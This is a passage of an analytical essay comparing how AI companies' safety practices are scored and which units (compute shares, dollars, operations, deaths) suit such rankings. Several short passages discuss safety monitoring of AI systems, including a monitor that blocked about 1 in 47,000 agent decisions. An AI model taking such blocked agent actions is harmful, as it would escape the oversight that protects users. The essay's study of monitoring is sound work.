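SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, uses a much more detailed method on much less evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

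Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the framework states a risk tolerance, the maximum amount of risk the company is willing to accept. A company could express this as economic damage for cyberattacks, as a number of deaths for biological weapons, or as a scenario it considers unacceptable. A promise to avoid "severe" harm earns little credit, because nobody can tell when a company has broken it. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance.

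The possible marks are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it gives limited information, and 75% if it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. The steps are smaller near the ends because the researchers wanted to separate a passing mention from no mention. On having an executive in charge of risk, for example, the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it.

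The researchers weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be. Anthropic came first with 34%, the average of 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance. OpenAI followed with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

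These scores are low partly because the standard is high. The researchers call it "aspirational" and point out that other dangerous industries took decades to develop such practices. They defend it by arguing that investors and regulators may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from an airline or a nuclear plant operator. Readers who find the standard unreasonable can still use the ranking, but not the absolute scores.

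An earlier SaferAI rating, from 2024, drew on all public documents. For the newer one, Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a model card describes what a company did once. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in 2022, but a reader can't tell whether it still does this. Reading only frameworks also keeps large companies from gaining an advantage just because they publish more.

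The drawback is that the rubric measures promises. A company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, and for promising an audit even if it picks a friendly auditor. Companies also don't lose marks for breaking promises. xAI had committed in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. It still scored 31%, the second-highest mark of the 12, on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm.

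SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this in a footnote and publish the quotation and reasoning behind every mark, so readers can check whether G42 earned its place. The result is still awkward because an organisation that helps to write a framework it later marks is bound to know what will score well. It would have been better to leave G42 out of the ranking or ask outsiders to score it.

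### Checking promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models by attacking them, protect their model weights, and mark AI-generated images and sound. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that they had kept these commitments.

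They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the White House's wording, and accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. The average was 53%. Apple scored only 13.3%, but it had signed five months before the cut-off date.

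A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough proof that a company kept a commitment. The company may have kept it anyway, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues still think it is fair to judge companies on public evidence, because the promises were public and most companies could disclose more without harming themselves. This is reasonable for most of the commitments, but less so for the protection of model weights, where full disclosure could help someone steal them.

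Protection of model weights also had the lowest scores. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure must be the right one, because the other scores rule out 22.9%. The commitment has three one-point indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven companies earned none and the other five earned at most two each, so the total cannot be more than 10 points, or 20.8%. Readers can catch a mistake like this only when the scoring rules are fixed and public.

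Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92.2%. But half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and the researchers gave them the points anyway because they had nothing to mark. The researchers did not do the same for the protection of model weights, although they acknowledge that this commitment is a poor fit for some of the companies, which largely don't develop models. A company's total therefore depends partly on which promises the researchers treated as not applicable. Leaving those promises out of the company's score would have been fairer.

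### Scoring transparency by itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies tell the public about their foundation models, which are large AI models that can serve many purposes. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), used 100 yes-or-no indicators about the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

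The researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators. Seven did, down from 14 the year before. The researchers wrote reports for six others that they considered important, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using what those companies had published. They also gave an AI agent the same task. For the average company, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on 8. It was better at finding facts scattered across many web pages than at reading a long technical document closely. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers checked everything it found.

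Two researchers scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond, and many sent corrections or new information. These responses raised the average score by 9.71 points, to 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources used to build a model.

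The average had been 58 in 2024. Some companies did become more secretive. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. But the size of the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the test, keeping only 9 of the 100 indicators as they were. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a vague list of what its model could do, while the new ones require a list of the abilities it specifically trained the model for. Making the indicators stricter was a good decision, since the old ones rewarded useless statements, but the researchers could have kept the scores comparable by rescoring the earlier editions, as NTI does.

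Transparency is only part of responsibility. IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders can examine how it builds its models, which is valuable, but they may find practices they object to.

### Judgement against repeatability

The four assessments differ in what they read as well as in how they score it.

| Assessment | Evidence | Method | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, news reports, survey | Seven reviewers with their own weights | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | Mistral, 0.33 |
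| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks only | 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own publications | 30 yes-or-no indicators | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
| Wan and colleagues | Company reports, or public documents where there was none | 100 yes-or-no indicators | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The main advantage of a panel is that experts can recognise when a policy doesn't reflect what a company does. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but the reviewers lowered Meta's governance grade because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. The White House study, by contrast, gave Meta the point for protecting children because the company works with two child-protection organisations. The researchers knew that the encryption on Meta's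 platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit any constructive step, even if the company's other behaviour contradicted it. They chose this rule because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter one. The rule treats every company alike, but it also lets a company earn the point while making the problem worse.

Reviewers can also use evidence that a rubric's criteria don't cover, such as a lawsuit or a policy that a company has quietly weakened. The panel judged the thresholds in xAI's framework "effectively non-binding", because crossing one isn't tied to any decision about releasing the model. A rubric could include a criterion for this, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

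The weakness of a panel is that another seven experts could read the same sheets and reach different grades without making a mistake. This panel sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Alibaba Cloud got a D− in that domain and Z.ai got an F, although the reviewers cited a retaliation case at Alibaba and none at Z.ai. There may be a good reason for this, but it isn't in the published comments.

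Rubrics do better here, though not perfectly. The 75.6% agreement in the White House study is less impressive than it sounds, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions with this mix of answers. The 89.4% agreement in the transparency index is much stronger, probably because it is easier to check whether a company has published a number than whether it "empowers" its safety team. At SaferAI, one researcher first marked three of the dimensions, another marked governance, and two more reviewed all the marks. The review catches mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen the first mark is likely to be influenced by it.

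A rubric also depends on judgement. Someone decided to use 65 criteria, chose them and set their weights. But these decisions come before the scoring and apply to every company, so critics can see and dispute them.

Using both methods for different jobs is probably best. Assessors with a rubric can record whether a company has a whistleblowing policy and what it covers, and a panel can then judge whether an employee could use it safely. The institute already does part of this, since its framework domain uses SaferAI's list of indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence. But it publishes only the panel's grades, so readers can't see where the panel departed from the list.

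### Companies that disclose little

All four assessments give higher scores to companies that publish a lot. That is the purpose of the transparency index, but it biases the other three, because a careful company with few public documents will score worse than it deserves.

Some of this bias is worth accepting. If silence didn't lower its score, a company with something to hide would publish nothing. NTI argues that outsiders can't rely on a country's precautions if they can't check them, and this also applies to companies. Most companies can correct a low score by publishing what they already do.

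The objection is that publishing takes staff and time, so how much a company publishes depends on more than safety. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the effort companies put in considerably affects their scores. One company told them that its team was too busy to prepare a report. A small developer could lose many points this way without being any less careful than a large one.

Disclosure can also hurt the company that discloses. OpenAI was the only company in the AI Safety Index to explain how outside testing of its models relates to their use by its own staff. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now recommends that it assess the risks of internal use earlier. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they didn't say. OpenAI also admitted in the survey that it has no written rule requiring it to notify an outside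 body of serious incidents. A good assessor should score such an answer higher than a blank, or companies will learn to leave difficult questions unanswered.

Assessors differ in how they treat companies that don't take part. The institute grades every company on its list, whether or not it answers the survey. Wan and colleagues scored six companies that had sent no report but left out ten others that had declined to take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those three avoided a low score by refusing, while xAI and Midjourney received low scores even though they had sent no report either. The researchers added the six to keep coverage broad after fewer companies volunteered, and chose them for their significance. But a reader who sees only the ranking may think the missing companies did nothing wrong. Listing them below the ranking as "declined" would help prevent that.

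SaferAI's ranking has a similar gap, because it includes only companies with a framework. Cohere, which kept its promise in Seoul to publish one, is in last place with 8%. Mistral broke the same promise and isn't ranked. It would have been simple and fair to give a zero to every company that broke the promise.

Voluntary safety policies are common in the United States, whereas Chinese companies more often follow government standards and draft rules. The Future of Life Institute therefore added a summary of Chinese regulation to its grading sheets, so that reviewers would not take the lack of a voluntary policy as proof that a company does nothing. This was sensible, but a summary of the law can't replace facts about a company. On incident reporting, the entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud contain the same two passages about Chinese regulations and nothing about what each company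 has done, so reviewers had no basis there to distinguish them. Chinese regulation does not explain all the low grades, though, since Mistral, a French company, came last.

When a company hasn't published enough evidence, graders can give it a range instead of a single score. Suppose a company meets 30 of 100 indicators and fails 20, and graders find no evidence on the other 50. Its score would be 30 if the unknowns all counted as failures and 80 if they all counted as successes. A company that meets 45 and fails 45 would have a range of 45 to 55. A single score that counts unknowns as failures puts the second company ahead, 45 to 30, but the ranges show that the first might be much better or much worse. Publishing ranges would also put pressure on the first company to publish more, without accusing it of anything.

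### Points for cooperating with the index maker

A more basic objection is that two of the AI Safety Index's ten indicators on information sharing concern a company's relations with the institute or its causes.

One item on the grading sheet records whether the company answered the institute's survey. The sheet gives no separate reason for including it, but an obvious one is that answering makes a company easier to hold to account, because the survey covers matters that companies seldom publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers. The institute also publishes the full responses, so the public benefits too.

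But a company that answers the survey can already gain from doing so, since reviewers see its answers under the relevant indicators. Giving it credit for taking part rewards it a second time. This credit also lets the grading organisation lower the grades of companies that won't deal with it, which looks bad even if the effect is small.

The effect is probably small. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.07 points, which is far too little to change the position of Mistral or Anthropic. However, Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer it. The indicator may have decided their order, but this can't be checked because the reviewers chose their own weights and did not publish them.

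The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may lead to better grades. Both are probably true to some extent, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

The other indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 public statement that the institute itself organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The institute included this indicator because it considers signing a public commitment to restraint where the danger is greatest, especially if a company's leaders sign. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's had signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but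 none of their leaders had.

The indicator has some value, because a company that signed and meant it would be accepting a real limit on its business. But it measures agreement with a particular policy. An executive who runs a very cautious company might not sign, believing that a ban would be impossible to enforce or would leave development to less careful companies. Another could sign and change nothing. Z.ai has no published safety framework and failed the domain on existential safety, so its chief executive's signature is not much of a guide to how the company behaves.

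The institute could answer both objections by listing the survey responses and signatures beside the grades but leaving them out of the scores. Readers who think this information matters could still consider it, and a company that disagrees with the institute about policy would have one less reason to dismiss its grade.

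## Measuring in money or in physical quantities

Much of the evidence about AI companies is yes or no, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy. Other evidence comes in amounts, and the choice of unit can reverse the order of a ranking. A monetary metric measures something in currency, such as safety spending, revenue or damages. A physical metric uses natural units, such as computing operations, tonnes emitted, injuries or deaths, or the kilograms of nuclear material in NTI's index.

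### What companies put into safety

Suppose three invented AI companies publish these figures:

| Company | Safety spending | Share of research budget | Share of computing power | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 million | 4% | 2% | 400 |
| B | $160 million | 8% | 10% | 150 |
| C | $30 million | 15% | 5% | 60 |

Company A leads in dollars and staff, C in share of research budget, and B in share of computing power. Totals favour large companies and shares tend to favour small ones. If other developers can use the results of safety research, A's $400 million probably does the most good. But the shares are a better measure of how much priority a company's managers give to safety.

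A share also needs a clear base, as one of OpenAI's safety promises shows. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, though many people remember it as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, and a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the total grows. If a company triples its computing power every year, an amount equal to 20% of the total in the first year is about 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth.

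The team apparently didn't get even the fixed amount. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI had not publicly explained how it would calculate the 20%, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the promise.

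Others have asked for a share of money instead. In October 2023, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A research budget pays for salaries as well as chips, so a company could meet this target and still give its safety teams little computing power.

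### What companies disclose now

Anthropic has made the most detailed recent disclosure. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how they divide their computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Anthropic's own figures for one week in July. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. For the part of that work that relies on AI systems, the share was about 12%. The other leading companies do not seem to have published comparable figures.

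Anthropic calls its numbers conservative. They exclude work that improves both safety and capability, and the computing power for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic also notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure total effort. These points are fair, though they all suggest the company does more than the 6% implies. The single week may also be unusual, since one large training run could lower the safety share.

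The 6% is a share of computing power, so it can't be compared directly with the call for a third of the budget. It does limit how much of the budget can go to safety, though. Suppose a company spends 70% of its research budget on computing power and uses 6% of that power for safety. That is about 4% of the budget. Even if all of the other 30% went to safety, the total would be only 34%, so the company could reach a third only if nearly all its research staff worked on safety.

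OpenAI's newer 20% figure is easy to confuse with the one in its 2023 promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. Monitoring means watching what models do, while the 2023 promise was for research. The new figure is also a percentage of the computing needed before monitoring is added. If 100 units of work need 20 extra units of monitoring, monitoring takes up 20 of 120 units, or 17% of the total. Anthropic's method would probably leave most of this out of the safety research share, as it does with classifiers. A table that put OpenAI's 20% beside Anthropic's 6% would therefore be badly misleading.

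### Why computing power is easier to check

Despite these problems, computing power is probably the most promising unit for comparing effort. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are expensive and countable, and data centre operators can log what each one does. By contrast, a finance department has a lot of freedom to decide which salaries count as safety spending.

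*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such reporting could work. A company logs every job its chips run, with the owner, the type of chip, the time and other details. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because newer chips do more work per hour. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into categories. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research, and an independent auditor checks them.

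Their made-up example of a disclosure shows how much depends on the categories:

| Use of computing power | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the data later feeds into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other research" is safety work, this company could truthfully report that it spends 4% of its total computing power on safety, or 6% of its research computing power. If it also counted the classifiers as safety work, it could report 8% of the total.

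Projects that serve two purposes make an even bigger difference. Dean and Larsen count a project as capability research if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. Suppose such mixed projects account for 10 of the 64 percentage points. A company that counted them as safety research would report that safety made up 14 of 68 points, or 21% of its research computing power, without any change in the work. The strict rule is better for a ranking because almost any improvement to a model can be described as making it safer.

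Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work on companies that try to mislead the auditor. They believe extra checks could keep the error at about 6%, which is low enough to catch a company that falsely claimed to have halved its capability research. But if that means 6% of all computing power, the error is larger than the entire 4% for other research in their example, so a ranking shouldn't place a company with a 6% safety share above one with a 4% share.

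An annual average also doesn't show when a company did the work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51% when the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and shouldn't be used as forecasts. But the point about timing is plausible, because knowledge gained before a dangerous capability arrives can protect people from the start.

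Staff numbers are the easiest figure to understand, but they are becoming less useful as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A company may now be able to expand its safety research a great deal without hiring anyone, and it can also keep a large safety team but give it too few chips.

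### A dollar does not buy a constant amount

Dollar figures are hard to compare over time, partly because the companies are growing so fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If safety had stayed at 5% of this spending, the dollar amount would have risen from about $22 million a year to an annual rate of about $2 billion.

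Prices also change. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Suppose a company spends $10 million one year on having AI models search its records for signs of misuse, and $5 million the next. If the task needs the same level of skill and its cost follows this trend, the smaller budget pays for more than six times as much searching. A ranking based on dollars would give the company a lower score in the second year, even though it did more searching.

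However, the 13-fold figure covers only the cost of running models, not training them, and salaries have not fallen as fast. It also describes a fixed level of performance, so it doesn't help a company that needs to test its newest model, which it must pay to run. The decline in costs also slows, from about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given level of performance to less than fivefold a year two years later.

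Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely with the method used. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracks the list prices of more than 3,000 models. The price of a given model fell by about a tenth each year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. The quality-adjusted estimate is also fragile. It changed by about two-thirds when Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

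An index maker adjusting safety budgets for falling prices would thus have to choose between a 13-fold fall, a halving and no fall at all. It would be better to ask companies what the money bought instead, such as how many tests they ran and on which models.

### Measuring size for legal thresholds

A country's or company's size affects whether it belongs in a ranking and how much a reader should expect of it. Lawmakers measure size for the same purpose, mostly in computing operations, revenue or both. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition, and training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of them.

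| Law | Computing threshold for a model | Revenue threshold for a company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in the previous year |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in the previous year |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. One with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs slightly more than 10²⁶. SB 53 also counts later work on the model, such as fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

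In California, a company that has trained a model above the computing threshold must publish information about each new model of that kind and report serious incidents. It must publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates together also exceed the revenue threshold. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue would therefore be exempt from the framework requirement, however powerful its model was. A large bank with only a small model would be exempt from all three requirements.

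The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their leading models. Later amendments replaced this test with one based on revenue and brought the law closer to California's. Training cost is more closely related to how dangerous a model is than revenue is, but it also depends on what a company pays for chips and electricity, so two companies could train identical models and only one of them exceed the $100 million threshold.

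In the EU, a model above the computing threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Its developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The rules use money mainly to set penalties. Developers of these general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

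Operations have a great practical advantage over revenue because a company knows roughly how many it will use before training starts, while revenue may not arrive until long after a model is in use. But a fixed computing threshold becomes less useful over time, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Revenue is a poor measure of danger but a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors. California's combination of the two therefore makes sense, except that it requires too little of rich start-ups with no sales.

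The same choice arises when an index maker divides safety spending by company size. Suppose two companies each spend $50 million on safety. The first has revenue of $1 billion and has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The second has revenue of $10 billion and has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. Relative to revenue, the first company spends ten times as much on safety as the second. Relative to operations, it spends a fifth as much. Operations seem the better base, since a company should match its precautions to the power of its models rather than to its sales.

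### Who is responsible for climate change

People have argued about units for longer in climate policy than in AI, and the climate figures are much better. The same country can be at either end of a ranking depending on the unit used.

Hickel (2020), in *Quantifying national responsibility for climate breakdown*, measures responsibility in tonnes of carbon dioxide above a fair share. The method starts from a safe limit of 350 parts of carbon dioxide per million parts of air, which the world passed in 1990. Humanity had emitted 830 billion tonnes between 1850 and then, so Hickel treats this as the safe budget and divides it among countries by their average population over the period from 1850 to 2015. A country's responsibility is its excess as a share of all countries' excesses:

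responsibility = (cumulative emissions − fair share) ÷ sum of all national excesses

The fair share of the United States is 41.5 billion tonnes, but it emitted 420.4 billion, an excess of 378.9 billion. All the national excesses add up to 949.6 billion tonnes, so the United States is responsible for 40%. China emitted 159.6 billion tonnes, less than its fair share of 189 billion, so it has no responsibility by this measure. From 1970 onwards, Hickel counts emissions where people consume goods, not where factories make them, which moves some of China's emissions to the countries that buy its goods.

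Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, estimate what countries would owe one another in dollars. The social cost of carbon is the damage from one extra tonne of emissions, and each country bears part of it. A country's net liability is the harm its current emissions do to others minus the harm others' emissions do to it:

net liability = (its emissions × damage per tonne to other countries) − (other countries' emissions × damage per tonne to it)

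On this basis China owes the most, about $8.1 billion a year, followed by Russia with $2 billion. Japan would receive the most, followed by France, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Measure | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of emissions in 2015 | 15% | 29% | 7% |
| Share of emissions, 1850–2015 | 26% | 12% | 3% |
| Share of emissions above a fair share | 40% | None | None |
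| Net liability per year | Receives $1.05 billion | Owes $8.07 billion | Owes $0.26 billion |

The first three rows all use tonnes, but they differ on whether China or the United States is more responsible. Switching to dollars doesn't by itself explain the last row. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the world wherever it comes from, so multiplying every country's tonnes by one price would leave the order unchanged.

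The order changes because Agarwala and Tol subtract the damage a country suffers, valued in dollars. Rich countries are less vulnerable, but they have so much expensive property and income to lose that their losses come to a large sum. Under the formula, a country owes money if its share of world emissions is larger than its share of the world's damage per tonne. The United States has a larger share of the damage than of emissions, so it comes out as a creditor.

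Agarwala and Tol call this conclusion perhaps surprising, and attribute it to counting current emissions and valuing damage in dollars. They also calculate a historical debt for emissions since 1960 and find a roughly similar pattern. This suggests that the valuation matters more than the period counted, although starting in 1960 leaves out more than a century of American and European emissions. Giving more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person than to one lost by a rich person would shift the damage strongly towards poor countries. Rich countries would also have to pay if poverty made countries much more vulnerable to climate change than the main estimate assumes.

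Hickel's method is more persuasive as a measure of responsibility, because a country doesn't become less responsible for its emissions by owning valuable property that others' emissions might damage. But it involves strong moral choices too. It gives everyone an equal claim on the atmosphere, holds countries responsible for emissions from a time when few people knew they were harmful, and assigns colonial emissions to the countries that later became independent. Its data also stop in 2015, when China had 29 billion tonnes of its share left and was emitting about 9 billion tonnes a year, so China has probably used up its share since then.

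### When money reverses the count of deaths

The same effect appears in a simpler case. Suppose an accident in a poor country kills 100 people and one in a rich country kills 20. An economist values each death at $0.5 million in the poor country and $10 million in the rich one.

| | Deaths | Value per death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in the poor country | 100 | $0.5 million | $50 million |
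| Accident in the rich country | 20 | $10 million | $200 million |

Measured in money, the accident that killed five times as many people is a quarter as bad. The value placed on preventing a death usually comes from what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Poor people mind dying as much as others do, but they would pay less because they have less money.

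Values like these can help a government decide how much of its own citizens' money to spend on safer roads. But in a responsibility ranking, they would let a company improve its score by moving its most dangerous work to a poor country. An index maker who needs a monetary total can apply one value everywhere. At $5 million per death, the two accidents cost $500 million and $100 million, so the one that killed more people again counts as worse.

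Counting deaths also leaves out ruined farmland, stolen data and power cuts, and an index that covers all of these needs some way to compare them. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by using both units. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Either is enough, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a life. This works well for a threshold but doesn't help to rank two companies when one has caused more deaths and the other more property damage.

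### Harm per mile

The total harm a company causes depends on how much of an activity it does as well as how carefully it does it. A rate accounts for this by dividing the harm by exposure, the amount of activity that could have caused it. Rates suit Waymo's driverless taxis because the distance they travel can be measured and injuries are common enough to count. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

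This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, though the company did the analysis itself. A fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads, because crashes are more frequent on busy city streets than on motorways, and a company could lower its rate by driving on safer roads.

A rate can also fall while the total grows. If a company cuts its injuries per mile to a tenth but drives a hundred times as far, it injures ten times as many people. For taxis the rate is still the right measure of care, because most passengers would otherwise have travelled in another car. It is less suitable for an activity people could do without. A laboratory that makes viruses more contagious shouldn't look more responsible because it ran more experiments and had the same number of accidents.

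Rates also become less informative as the harm becomes rarer. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* miles, a standard approximation puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ *n* per mile. If a fleet drove 300 million miles without a death, its death rate would probably be below one per 100 million miles. The American average is slightly above that, so even this perfect record would barely show that the fleet was safer than average. For a disaster that might happen once in a century, no company will accumulate enough exposure to reveal a difference.

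AI companies are starting to publish figures that look like rates of harm. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its AI agents made in August 2026, and its real-time monitoring blocked about 1 in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month, according to IT之家. But blocked actions do no harm, and a company could lower the rate by making its agents safer or its monitoring less sensitive. The figure would be more useful if outsiders planted a known number of dangerous actions and reported how many the monitor caught.

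### Insurance premiums as a measure of recklessness

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk have proposed making developers pay for the risk they impose on others. If companies had to insure themselves against the damage they might cause, insurers would charge reckless companies more. The premiums would then amount to a ranking in dollars, set by insurers who lose money when they misjudge the risk.

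The basic calculation is simple:

fair premium = chance of the loss × size of the loss

Insurance premiums include the insurer's costs and profit, and comparing companies would require policies with the same cover. Premiums can work well as a measure of risk for ordinary losses. Car insurers have millions of past claims to learn from, and insurers already charge less for nuclear plants with good safety ratings.

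An insurance premium leaves out any damage beyond what the company and its insurer can pay, which is the damage people worry about most. Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, so its expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the company and its insurer together can pay at most $50 billion, their expected loss is only $50 million a year, and the insurer sets the premium accordingly. A rival with the same chance of causing $50 billion of damage would pay the same premium, although its expected damage is a twentieth as large.

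In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could sell cover for almost nothing. Supporters of the idea therefore suggest that companies compensate people in advance for putting them at risk. But people would demand very different sums, and some would refuse any amount. A company might also offer a share of the vast wealth it hopes to create, which would cost it nothing today and so put no pressure on it to be careful.

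Insurers would also have no past cases to learn from. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical experienced forecaster with a good record put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the typical AI expert put it at 3%. An insurer who believed the experts would charge about eight times as much to insure the same company as one who believed the forecasters.

A ranking needs only the order, so this disagreement might not matter if one insurer priced every company in the same way. But with no past claims to base prices on, the insurer would have to judge the companies from their safety frameworks and test results, as a grading panel does, and express its judgement in dollars. Its judgement might still be better than an ordinary panel's because it has money at stake, although it would lose nothing more once damages exceeded the policy limit.

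### What each unit is good for

Most of these figures become much harder to misread when the publisher adds one other number.

| Unit | Good for | Publish it with |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending in dollars | Showing the scale of an effort within one year | What the money bought |
| Share of budget or computing power | Showing a company's priorities | The total, and what counts as safety |
| Computing operations | Deciding which developers to watch | The model's results on tests of dangerous capabilities |
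| Revenue | Deciding how many duties a company can afford | The computing power behind its largest model |
| Tonnes, injuries or deaths | Comparing harm across rich and poor countries | The period, and the number of people at risk |
| Damage in dollars | Compensation, and harm to property | The number of deaths, and the value given to each |
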